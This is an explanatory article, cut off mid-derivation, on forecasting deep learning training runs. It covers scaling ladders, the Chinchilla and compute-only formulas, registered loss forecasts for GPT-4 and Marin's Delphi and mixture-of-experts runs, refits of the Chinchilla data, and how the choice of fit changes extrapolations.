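# How predictable is deep learning? What can be forecast about training runs and the abilities of the models they produce

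## What it means to predict a training run

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A computer sets these numbers by working through examples, and a training run is one such process from the first example to the finished network. The largest runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and developers can rarely afford to repeat one because a setting turned out badly. They therefore train small networks first and try to work out from those how the large one will perform. Predicting a training run here means estimating a numerical result before it is known.

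### One run from start to finish

A convenient example is the largest model in Delphi, a family of language models built to test how well large models can be predicted from small ones. Delphi comes from Marin, an open lab that publishes its code, data, experiments and mistakes as it works. Marin's *About Delphi* gives the figures in unusual detail.

Marin took text from public collections of web pages, program code and mathematical writing, and split it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Delphi's vocabulary has 128,256 different tokens, and the run processed 628 billion tokens. The network had 25 billion parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random.

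During training, the network reads text and, at each position, assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty at that position is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. *Delphi 1e22 (9.7B)*, an online demonstration of a smaller Delphi model, colours each token by this penalty and reaches full red at 4.61 nats, where p is 0.01. The loss is the average penalty over a large amount of text, and lower is better. A loss of L nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens is e^(−L), so 2.3 nats corresponds to a probability of one in ten. A network that assigned every token in Delphi's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 11.8 nats.

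After each batch of text, the training program calculates whether raising or lowering each of the model's 25 billion parameters would reduce the loss, and moves each one slightly in that direction. Marin's run took 74,883 of these steps, each on about 8.4 million tokens. A run's compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) it uses. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 9.4 × 10²² for this run, close to the 10²³ that Marin states.

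Hyperparameters are the settings people choose before a run, such as the batch size and the learning rate, which governs how far the parameters move at each step. Marin raised the learning rate over the first 10% of the run and lowered it to zero over the last 20%. The seed, also set in advance, is the number that fixes the random choices in a run. Two runs that differ only in seed have slightly different final losses, and the gap between them shows how much the loss varies by chance.

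All this is pretraining, usually the largest stage. It produces a model that continues text, which developers then adapt for use through post-training. *About Delphi* describes a model that had no post-training, but *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* documents a later reinforcement learning run on it. The model tried each competition maths problem eight times, a program checked the final answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely. The share of correct answers on the training problems rose from about 4% to about 29%. The recipe's default setting for randomness in the answers was too high for this run, because a sweep of that setting showed that the training signal collapsed above roughly half the default.

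The last stage is testing the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The benchmark score is the share the model gets right. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found that the pretrained Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They sampled 64 answers to each problem because a language model picks its tokens partly at random and may solve a problem on one attempt but fail on the next. The proportion of correct answers to a problem estimates its pass rate.

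*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the architecture, data, objective and update rule of a training run are all explicit, and that researchers can record every parameter at every step. The paper attributes the difficulty of prediction to the billions of quantities that interact during training and to the data, which are hard to describe simply. The only exact way to find out what a run will produce is to carry it out. Every other method is a shortcut and has to be judged by how much accuracy it loses.

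### What there is to forecast

The most common target is the final loss, a single number that averages over an enormous amount of text and tends to change smoothly as models grow. A related target is the choice of hyperparameters. This forecast is a decision, such as picking the learning rate expected to be about the best at full size, and checking it properly would require training the large model several times.

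A forecaster can also wait until a run has begun and then try to predict the rest of its loss curve. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs and gave forecasters the first 20% of each. Such forecasts are useful because a developer who can see early that a run is going badly can stop paying for it.

Customers, investors and safety teams want to know what a model can do, so benchmark scores are more useful to predict than the loss, but they are also harder to predict from it. The loss averages over all kinds of text, while a benchmark may depend on a tiny part of it, and van Adrichem and colleagues note that a lower loss does not reliably mean better performance on a task.

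A model's behaviour is even harder to predict, because developers can forecast scores only on tests that exist, and nobody has thought to test everything a model might do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes the video game AI Dungeon, whose makers had adapted OpenAI's language model GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found that with the right inputs they could get the game to discuss any topic.

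Finally, people forecast the year when a model from any developer will first manage a given task. Such a forecast isn't tied to a particular training run. It depends on how training works, but also on budgets, chips and methods that may not exist yet, so a wrong date doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster was wrong about deep learning.

### What makes a forecast a real test

Most numerical forecasts of loss start from a scaling ladder, a series of increasingly large models trained with the same recipe. The forecaster fits a scaling law to the ladder, which is a formula that relates the loss to model size, data or compute, usually a power law plus a constant. The constant is the irreducible loss, which larger models and more data do not remove, and the rest is the reducible loss.

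It is easy to fit a smooth curve to finished training runs, but a good fit is weak evidence that the curve will predict larger ones. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) fitted curves to four published ladders (series of runs at increasing scale) in the standard way, then searched for other curves that matched the same runs at least as well. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest run's compute, the curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) had already reported that the best-fitting parameters do not generally extrapolate best, and argued for judging scaling laws by their error on larger runs not used in the fit.

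One way to do so is a backtest, in which the forecaster uses results that already exist but keeps some of them out of the fit. *Meta Models* (2026) did this with Delphi, fitting its method to 81 runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and then forecasting seven larger ones. Its average error was 0.0093 nats, compared with 0.0182 for the Delphi team's own earlier forecast. That average mostly reflects the six runs closer in compute to those used in the fit. On the seventh, at 10²³ FLOPs, the error was 0.032 nats, more than five times the average for the other six. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the Delphi team, which had to make its forecast before the results existed.

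The general weakness of backtests is that someone who can see the answers has many small chances to adjust the method, often without meaning to. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger with forecasts of how far a social media post will spread. A model can predict whether a post will get at least ten re-posts with nearly 100% accuracy, while a model on the same data explains about 35% of the variation in the number of re-posts. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result. Hofman and colleagues want researchers to declare the question, the measure of error and the baseline before they train anything.

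Forecasters lose that freedom when they register a forecast, meaning they record it before the result exists. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early case. The company predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run began, without using partial results from the run, and reported high accuracy. It withheld the model's size and compute, so outsiders cannot redo the fit. Marin's registered forecast for the largest Delphi run was within 0.2% of the final loss. These are the most convincing results of their kind, but each covers only one run, so neither shows how often the method fails.

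How far a forecast extrapolates matters as much as how accurate it is. The extrapolation ratio is the compute of the run being forecast divided by that of the largest run in the fit. It was 333 for Delphi and at least 10,000 for the forecast of GPT-4's loss. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of any error in the fitted exponent grows with the logarithm of this ratio. If the curve passes exactly through the largest small run but its exponent is off by 0.01, the forecast of the reducible loss is off by about 2% at a ratio of 10, 6% at 333 and 10% at 10,000. Real curves can fail at much smaller ratios. In *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024), one fitted power law failed to hold over a tenfold extrapolation and another over a thirtyfold one.

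Whether 0.2% is a small error depends on how much the loss varies between seeds. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) measure the absolute relative error, which is the gap between forecast and actual loss divided by the actual loss. Based on earlier work, they estimate that changing only the seed can make a difference of up to about 4%, and they conclude that nobody should expect a scaling law to do better than that. Delphi's results suggest that a carefully controlled ladder can do better. In the *Meta Models* backtest, the three seeds at 10²¹ FLOPs missed a common forecast by 0.005 nats on average, so they can lie at most 0.015 nats apart, well under 1% of a loss of two or three nats. However, the largest run had only one seed, so we don't know how much chance affected its result.

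A forecast also has to beat a simple baseline. When Choshen and colleagues assumed that the large model would be no better than the best small one, the average error was 18%, so an error of 4% is a real improvement. For a run already under way, the natural baseline is to repeat the last value seen. Zhao and colleagues use this baseline in a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the baseline's. A score of 0 means the forecast is no better than the baseline, and 1 means it is perfect. The best language model in their tests scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves, so its error was about a third of the baseline's.

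### Where the question came from

Before 2017, researchers had seen regular learning curves in single applications. That year, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu looked for them across machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and reported the results in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They cut each training set into nested portions, each about twice the size of the last, searched for the best model at every size, and plotted its error on fresh data. The work took roughly 50 years of processor time. With very little data the models did no better than guessing, but with more data their error fell as a power law, ε = αm^β, where m is the amount of data. The group expected the error to level off eventually, but did not reach that point on any real task.

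The exponents were surprising because existing theory mostly gave β as −0.5 or −1, while the measured values usually lay between −0.07 and −0.35. For models that predict words, β was about −0.066. Taken at face value, that means doubling the data cuts the loss by 4.4%, and halving the loss takes nearly 40,000 times the data. With an exponent of −0.5, halving the loss would take four times the data. Better architectures lowered the curve without changing its slope. Nobody could derive the slope, and Hestness and colleagues said that one had to measure it.

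By the standards above, "predictable" overstated these results, which were mostly curves fitted to finished runs. When the largest language models deviated from the fitted curve, the researchers tuned the hyperparameters harder, which closed much of the gap. That is sensible engineering, but it means the law was partly a target for tuning. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) extended the approach by predicting error from model size and data size together.

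By 2022 it was established that loss improves smoothly as models grow. Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, observed that specific abilities nonetheless appear abruptly, and described this combination as a paradox. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, but accuracy rose to 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Gopher, a model from the company DeepMind, scored under 30% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, at all sizes below 6 billion parameters, and reached 60% at 280 billion. Researchers call such a jump emergence. Ganguli and colleagues compared it to the weather, which is harder to predict on a given day than as a seasonal average, and said it was unclear when or why the jumps occur.

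Their examples came from finished curves, with few model sizes in the range where scores rose sharply. Nobody had registered a careful forecast of GPT-3's ability to add and seen it fail. So the contrast between predictable loss and unpredictable abilities is a hypothesis, and later evidence is mixed. OpenAI extrapolated GPT-4's pass rates on all but the 15 hardest of a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It did well, but warned that some capabilities remained hard to predict. On Delphi, van Adrichem and colleagues found that a standard scaling law, fitted to the scores of models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, underpredicted the largest model's GSM8K score by 13 percentage points. In a backtest that gave the same small models partial help with each problem, they came within 3 points.

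## Predicting the final loss of a large run from small ones

To forecast the final loss of a large run, a developer trains a scaling ladder (a series of smaller models of increasing size), fits a formula to their final losses, and puts the large run's size into the formula. Nearly all the work goes into the ladder, because the formula applies to the large run only if the small runs resemble the large one in everything but size.

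### The two formulas

The simpler formula uses only compute:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the final loss, C is the compute and c is the irreducible loss. The term aC^b is the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute grows because b is negative, and a sets its scale. Weng (2026) points out in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that a power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Because the formula also includes the constant c, only the reducible loss forms a straight line, so the forecaster has to estimate c to know which line to extend.

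L(C) takes for granted that somebody has already decided how to spend the compute. The same number of operations can train a big network on a little text or a small network on a lot of it, and the losses will differ. A second formula therefore treats model size and data separately:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is again the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on finite data. A and B set the size of these terms, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.34, doubling the parameters cuts A/N^α by 21%. The formula comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, usually called the Chinchilla study after the language model they trained.

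To estimate five constants, the developer has to vary N and D independently across the ladder. A common design is the IsoFLOP grid, in which the developer fixes a compute budget, trains several models that split it differently between parameters and tokens, and repeats this at other budgets. A program then adjusts the constants until the mismatch between the formula's losses and the measured ones stops shrinking. It does this from many starting points because a single search can get stuck on a poor answer.

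The formula is only meant for a certain range. With the Chinchilla constants and 1,000 tokens of training text, the data term alone comes to 59 nats, about five times the loss of a network that assigns the same probability to every token in Delphi's vocabulary. A huge network that trains over and over on a small amount of text can also memorise it and get worse at predicting anything else, whereas the formula implies that a bigger network always has a lower loss. These forecasts work best for runs that make about one pass through plenty of text.

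### A worked example

The original Chinchilla constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Other researchers have since disputed them, but they are good enough to show the method. The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

- Model size: 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4 divided by that is 0.083 nats.
- Data: 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, and 410.7 divided by that is 0.163 nats.
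- Total: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 nats, which means the correct token got a probability of about one in seven on geometric average.

For a fixed amount of compute, the loss curve is nearly flat around the best split between parameters and tokens, so a developer who gets the split somewhat wrong changes the loss forecast only slightly. With a quarter of the parameters and four times the tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.93. In the other direction, with 280 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, it gives 1.98.

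The example also shows that a small percentage error in the predicted loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. About 87% of the 1.94 nats is the irreducible constant, and the other 0.247 nats depends on the size of the run, so even a tenfold increase in compute would lower the total loss by only 3.7%. An error of 0.2% of the total is 0.0039 nats, or 1.6% of the reducible loss. To lower the loss by that amount, a developer would have to raise both the parameters and the tokens by a little over 5%, and so the compute by about 11%. Lowering the loss by 1% would take about 70% more compute.

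So percentages of total loss make a forecast look more accurate than it is, and it's worth converting them into compute before judging the forecast. A 0.2% error is still not easy to achieve. The formula predicts a loss of 2.27 for a model trained with 300 times less compute, which would have about 4 billion parameters and 81 billion tokens of training data. A forecaster who assumed that the large model would do no better would be off by 17%. A forecast with a 0.2% error is off by only about 1% of the drop from 2.27 to 1.94.

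### GPT-4

OpenAI used the compute-only formula to forecast GPT-4's final loss. The company said that extensive tuning directly on a model of that size was not feasible, so it had built a training system meant to behave the same way at very different scales. The forecast tested whether the system did. OpenAI fitted a, b and c to models trained by the same method with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute.

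The company focused on loss because loss tends to be less noisy than other measures. It measured the loss on its own internal codebase, which was convenient, large and absent from the training data. A model that had memorised the code during training would have had a low loss on it even if it predicted new code poorly. But program code is a narrow kind of text, so an accurate forecast of the loss on code is not direct evidence about the loss on other text, such as novels or web pages.

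The published evidence is a graph in which GPT-4 lies on the dotted line through the smaller models. OpenAI gave no figure for the error, and it scaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 equals 1. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.2% error from a 1% error on such a graph. In the worked example, the smaller error corresponds to a tenth of the compute and the larger one to more than half. The forecast showed that one company could extrapolate a very long way without an obvious failure, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how precise it was.

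### Delphi and Marin's later runs

Marin's Delphi models, from 2026, are much more useful as evidence because the recipe, checkpoints and losses are public. Marin describes Delphi as a recipe that turns any compute budget into a model configuration, a set of models trained with that recipe, and a scaling law that uses the smaller models to predict the larger ones. The smallest models in the set used 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. To test the law, the team held out its best configurations at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs.

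Marin's "one recipe" is a fixed set of rules for choosing hyperparameters at each scale, so Marin didn't have to make a fresh judgement for the expensive run. A model from the top of the ladder, trained with 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, has 6.7 billion parameters, and the model from the largest Delphi run has 25 billion. Both are about 100 times as wide as they are deep, and both were trained with the same learning-rate schedule on sequences of 4,096 tokens. The batch size, however, rose from about 131,000 tokens per step to 8.4 million. A fixed rule also lowers the learning rate in longer runs by multiplying it by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. This factor is 0.74 for the smaller model's 7 billion tokens and 0.19 for the larger model's 628 billion.

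Delphi's design removed one hyperparameter, the strength of weight decay. Developers often use weight decay to stop the parameters from growing too large, by continually pulling them towards zero. Delphi's optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) makes weight decay unnecessary by holding the overall size of each main block of parameters at its starting value.

If the worked example is a fair guide, the 0.2% error in Marin's registered forecast corresponds to about a tenth of the compute. Some of this accuracy was probably luck. For a loss of two or three nats, 0.2% is only 0.004 to 0.006 nats, while *Meta Models* reports an average error of 0.018 nats across all seven of the team's larger runs. The forecasts were therefore typically worse for the other six runs, although those runs were closer in compute to the ladder. The average is a better guide to the method's accuracy than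 the single best result.

Marin then tried the procedure on a different kind of network, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, but each token passes through only a few of them, so the model can have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that, before launch, the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion were active for each token. The run used 10²³ FLOPs, as many as the largest Delphi run.

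The model's final loss was lower than forecast, which still counts as a forecasting error. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, put the result within 1% of the registered figure, so the loss must have been between about 2.23 and 2.25, and the error could be up to five times Delphi's. Hall also put the new recipe's theoretical speedup over Delphi's at 6.7 times. A forecast for the new model based on the old Delphi curve would have been off by roughly that factor in compute, a far bigger mistake than even a 1% error in loss.

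The most recent forecast is harder to score. In August 2026 Marin launched a mixture-of-experts run with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's engineers, announced a public forecast of the run's loss on Paloma, a standard collection of test text, in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The forecast was based on runs 300 times smaller. The team intended to keep improving the model during training, so it described the forecast as a lower bound on the model's performance.

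The run finished pretraining on 5 November. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) records that by then the team had updated the data mixture, started a second data phase and lengthened the stretches of text that the model reads from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. These changes are sensible for a model people want to use, but they mean that the finished run differs from the one forecast from the ladder. Only a final loss above the forecast would clearly count against it, because a loss well below it could come from either the changes or an error in the curve.

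### A test on particle collisions

All of these forecasts are for language models and come from two organisations. *Predict before you train* (Uslu, Nachman and Ré, 2026) tests the method on jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. The network uses the particles in a jet to assign it to one of 210 classes, most of which describe the process that produced the jet. The loss is again the average of −ln p for the correct answer.

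Researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to 136 points from ten compute budgets of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. For each point, they tried several learning rates and seeds and kept the run with the lowest loss. They then trained five larger models.

| Parameters | Compute relative to the largest budget in the fit | Forecast loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5× | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
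| 35 million | 10× | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19× | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37× | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113× | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The average error was 0.26%, and the largest error was on the model closest to the runs used for the fit, so there is no sign here that the forecast got worse with distance. However, the five measured losses differ by only about 3.5% from first to last. Guessing their average, 0.769, for every model would have given an average error of 0.9%, though nobody could have known that average in advance. Being within 1% is therefore not much of an achievement on this task, but 0.26% is clearly better than the constant guess.

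Errors in loss also convert into compute differently here. The irreducible loss in this fit was close to zero, but the data exponent was only 0.059, compared with 0.28 for Chinchilla. Because the loss falls so slowly with more data, a small error in loss corresponds to a much larger percentage change in data. With the model size held constant, an error of 0.26% is equivalent to about 5% of the training data under the fitted formula, and the worst error, 0.66%, to about 12%.

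There are two reasons to treat this agreement with caution. First, all five models processed about the same number of jets, so comparing them tests the model-size term but barely tests the data term. Second, Uslu and colleagues used a smoothed training loss. That is fine for the small runs, which made less than one pass through the data, so every jet was new to the network. But the five large runs made about 2.8 passes, and a network can do better on jets it has already seen. Some of the agreement may therefore come from memorisation that happened to offset an error in the curve. Measuring the loss on a fixed set of unseen jets would have shown whether this happened.

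The constants were much less certain than the forecasts. When the researchers refitted the formula to random subsets of the runs, the exponent α mostly ranged from 0.14 to 0.29, and an irreducible loss anywhere between 0 and about 0.2 fitted almost equally well. Different combinations of constants can give nearly the same losses over a limited range, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that the fitted exponent or irreducible loss is correct.

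### When the method works

The accurate forecasts depended on a recipe that stayed stable as the models grew. Marin lacked such a recipe for an earlier model with 32 billion parameters. Hall recalls that the team more or less guessed the hyperparameters and started the run. The loss began to spike, and the team had to change the architecture partway through to finish training. A curve fitted to smooth small runs would have been little use for predicting that model's loss, because it has no term for instability.

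A ladder of small runs can also expose training problems while fixing them still takes little compute, which may be more useful to a developer than the forecast itself. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report, Stanford's Marin project trained models at four sizes from 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters before its 535-billion-parameter run. The ladder used about 1% of the final run's compute. In the small runs, the team noticed abnormal gradients, the quantities that determine how far each parameter moves at a step, and added a penalty term to stop training from diverging.

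The small runs also have to be well tuned, including the smallest. Suppose a ladder covers a hundredfold range of compute, as Delphi's did, and bad settings leave the reducible loss of the smallest model 5% too high. A line through the smallest and largest models in the ladder will then be too steep, by about 0.01 in the exponent. Extended another 333-fold in compute, it will predict a reducible loss about 6% too low for the large run. In the worked example that is 0.8% of the total loss, or four times the error of Delphi's forecast. Fitting many runs at once reduces the error but doesn't remove it if all the smallest models are badly tuned.

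Control over the recipe probably explains much of the gap between Marin's accuracy and the more pessimistic estimates. Choshen and colleagues thought an error of about 4% was the best anyone should expect. They fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 published models, using whatever settings the developers had chosen, whereas Marin could design every run in its ladder to forecast the next one.

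The training data must also keep the same composition. Some text is easier to predict, so the same network will have a lower loss on program code full of repeated phrases than on a collection of poems. If the large run gets a different mixture, its loss can change for reasons unrelated to its size. The text used to measure the loss must stay the same too, which is why OpenAI tested on one codebase and Marin on Paloma.

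Losses on the same test text are comparable only if the models split it into tokens the same way. Suppose a model assigns a passage a total penalty of 500 nats. If the passage has 250 tokens, the loss is 2.0 nats per token. A vocabulary with longer tokens might split it into 200, which would raise the loss to 2.5 even though the passage is exactly as probable. In November 2026, OpenAI published losses for its models going back several years. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted a concern that the figures might not be corrected for the new vocabulary OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Dividing the total penalty by the number of bytes instead of tokens avoids the problem. The problem doesn't arise within a ladder like Delphi's, because every model uses the same vocabulary.

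A forecaster who meets all these conditions still has to estimate how far off the forecast might be, and the usual statistical formulas do this poorly. They assume that the fitted curve has the right shape and that the errors around it follow a bell curve. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi tested standard confidence intervals in a simulation and found that they contained the true loss less often than they should once the forecast went beyond the compute range of the fit. Developers most need reliable intervals beyond that range, because they can already afford the runs within it.

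## How the choice of fit changes the forecast

After the small runs finish, the forecaster has to decide which of them to include, how to count their parameters, which formula to fit and how to search for its constants. Reasonable people make different choices, and their forecasts can differ by far more than the 0.2% error of Marin's best forecast.

### Kaplan against Chinchilla

The best-known disagreement is about how to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best number of parameters for a compute budget C grows as C^0.73. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the best number of tokens grows as C^0.27. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at about 0.50 in the Chinchilla study. With 100 times more compute, a developer following Kaplan would train a model 29 times larger on 3.5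 times as much text, while one following Hoffmann would increase both tenfold. Slides by Porian and colleagues give Kaplan's exponent for parameters as 0.88 before post-processing.

Much of the gap came from how Kaplan's group counted parameters. According to Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Kaplan left out the embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. These make up a much larger share of small models than of big ones. For example, a small model might have 26 million embedding parameters and 19 million others, and a large one 256 million and 12.6 billion. The large model is about 290 times bigger in total, but about 660 times bigger without the embeddings. Leaving them out therefore makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study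 with Kaplan's way of counting and only small models, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's. They recommend counting all parameters.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result on two collections of web text and identified three causes of the discrepancy. The first, which overlaps with Pearce and Song's explanation, is that Kaplan's compute figures omitted the network's last layer, which calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. The second is warmup, the period at the start of a run when the learning rate rises. At a small compute budget, larger models get the fewest training steps, so a long warmup hurts them most and makes the best model size appear smaller than it is. The third is that the optimiser's settings need tuning separately at each scale.

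After these corrections, the results agreed closely with Hoffmann's. Hoffmann's group had implied that the discrepancy came from how the learning rate falls during a run, but Porian and colleagues found that careful decay was not essential. This is good evidence by the standards of after-the-fact explanations, because both groups could produce the wrong exponent on purpose.

The choice between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's splits of compute affects the loss less than their exponents suggest, because the loss changes little near the best split. If the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model is scaled up to 100 times the compute, the loss calculated from the refitted constants below is only 0.004 nats higher with Kaplan's split than with Hoffmann's. Making up that difference would still take over a third more compute, which is a significant expense at this scale.

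### Refitting the Chinchilla runs

Hoffmann's group estimated the best split in three ways. Two of them implied about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio the group used for its 70-billion-parameter model. The third, which fitted the five-constant formula L(N, D), implied about 70. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to find out why the third estimate differed.

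"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" didn't have the original measurements, so it reconstructed 245 runs from a graph in the Chinchilla paper. Each point's position showed model size and compute, and its colour showed the loss, which could be recovered to within about 0.01. The replication left out five runs with unusually high losses, all trained on less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and fitted the formula to the other 240. The refit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. These values imply about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the Chinchilla paper's other two methods.

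The original constants had two problems. Hoffmann's paper rounded β to 0.28 from the 0.2849 given in comments in its source file, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The search for the constants also stopped too early, because the program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, and this made the remaining improvements look too small to pursue. Hoffmann's group later confirmed this.

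The table shows the loss each set of constants gives for three models, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The last model uses 100 times the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Parameters and tokens | Original, as printed | Original, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion and 20 billion | 2.580 | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| 70 billion and 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion and 14 trillion | 1.814 | 1.806 | 1.886 |

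The gap between the predictions of the printed constants and the refit grows from 0.037 nats at 70 billion parameters to 0.072 nats at 700 billion. For the unrounded original constants, the gap from the refit grows from 0.053 to 0.080. At 1 billion parameters, well inside the range of the fitted runs, the unrounded constants and the refit agree to within 0.001 nats, so a run of that size would not help in choosing between them. They differ in their estimates of the irreducible loss, and this difference only becomes visible in larger models. The refit puts the irreducible loss at 1.817, so if it is right, no amount of compute would reach the 1.814 that the printed constants predict for the largest model. But that difference of 0.003 is much smaller than the standard error of 0.03 on the refit's irreducible loss.

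Hoffmann's group had also reported far too much certainty. Its 80% interval for the exponent that governs model size ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Researchers often compute such an interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the runs, refitting the formula to each, and measuring how much the constants vary. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times wider, and calculated that one as narrow as Hoffmann's would have required some 600,000 training runs, whereas Hoffmann's group had trained a little over 400. The early stopping was again responsible, because the constants hardly moved from their starting values in each search.

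*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with a more precise reading of the graph. It estimated an exponent of about 0.50 and an interval about 0.045 wide, and could reproduce the narrow interval by starting every refit from the finished fit. The Chinchilla study's main advice therefore still held, but its most quoted formula was wrong by enough to matter for forecasting.

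Even when the search runs to the end, the exponent depends on which runs are included in the fit. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, Zhao and Ren (2026) fitted a power-law formula to the 221 of the same 245 runs that had at most 4 billion parameters, and got an exponent for model size of 0.67. When they dropped the runs with losses above 3.15, it fell to 0.56. When they kept that cut-off but included all model sizes, it was 0.48. The same set of runs can therefore support advice close to Kaplan's or close to Hoffmann's.

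Zhao and Ren also tested these fits on the larger models they had held out. Dropping the high-loss runs reduced the average error from 1.92% to 1.34% on the 23 large models with losses below the cut-off. When the one remaining large model was included, the cut-off instead raised the average error from 1.96% to 2.34%. This was also a backtest, so the cut-off may just happen to suit the known results.

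### Many curves through the same points

Rounding and early stopping are fixable mistakes, but Mlodozeniec and Frei studied an ambiguity that remains even when nobody makes a mistake. They used four ladders of 81 to 149 runs each, from Apple, Meta, Marin's Delphi and the Chinchilla study. The ladders gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

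The standard search keeps the best result from many starting points, but this doesn't guarantee that it has found the best possible fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore divided the range of possible constants into boxes and calculated, for each box, the smallest misfit that any curve with constants in that box could have. If this was larger than the misfit of the best curve found so far, they discarded the box. Otherwise they split it and repeated the calculation. They found that the standard search, from 3,125 starting points, had ended with a misfit between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Part of the 14-to-146 range therefore arises because the search missed the best fit.

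To isolate the rest, they made up a ladder of ten losses with 2% random noise. Two curves fitted it almost equally well, with misfits less than 0.12% apart and within 1% of the best possible fit. When the curves were extended to 300 times the largest run's compute, their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 75. Among all the curves within 1% of the best fit, the highest predicted loss at that point was twice the lowest.

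The example shows that near-perfect fits can disagree badly, but not how often they do. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the made-up ladder to be ambiguous, with a slope that changes partway along, and its noise is larger than the differences between seeds in Delphi's runs. Small differences in loss also correspond to large ratios of compute wherever the loss curve is nearly flat. And the study measured how much the curves disagreed with one another, not how far they were from the results of larger runs. Delphi's ladder is one of the four, yet Marin's forecast from it was within 0.2% of the largest run's loss. An ambiguous ladder can therefore still produce a good forecast, but the quality of the fit doesn't indicate whether it will.

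### Why the ratio of tokens to parameters has to vary

Forecasters can control one source of ambiguity, the ratio of training tokens to parameters. Many developers use the same ratio for every model in a ladder, often 20 tokens per parameter, because they intend to train the large model that way. The number of tokens then rises in proportion to the number of parameters, so the fit cannot separate their effects on the loss.

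The algebra is short. If D = kN and the two exponents are equal, the formula becomes

L = E + (A + Bk^(−α))N^(−α)

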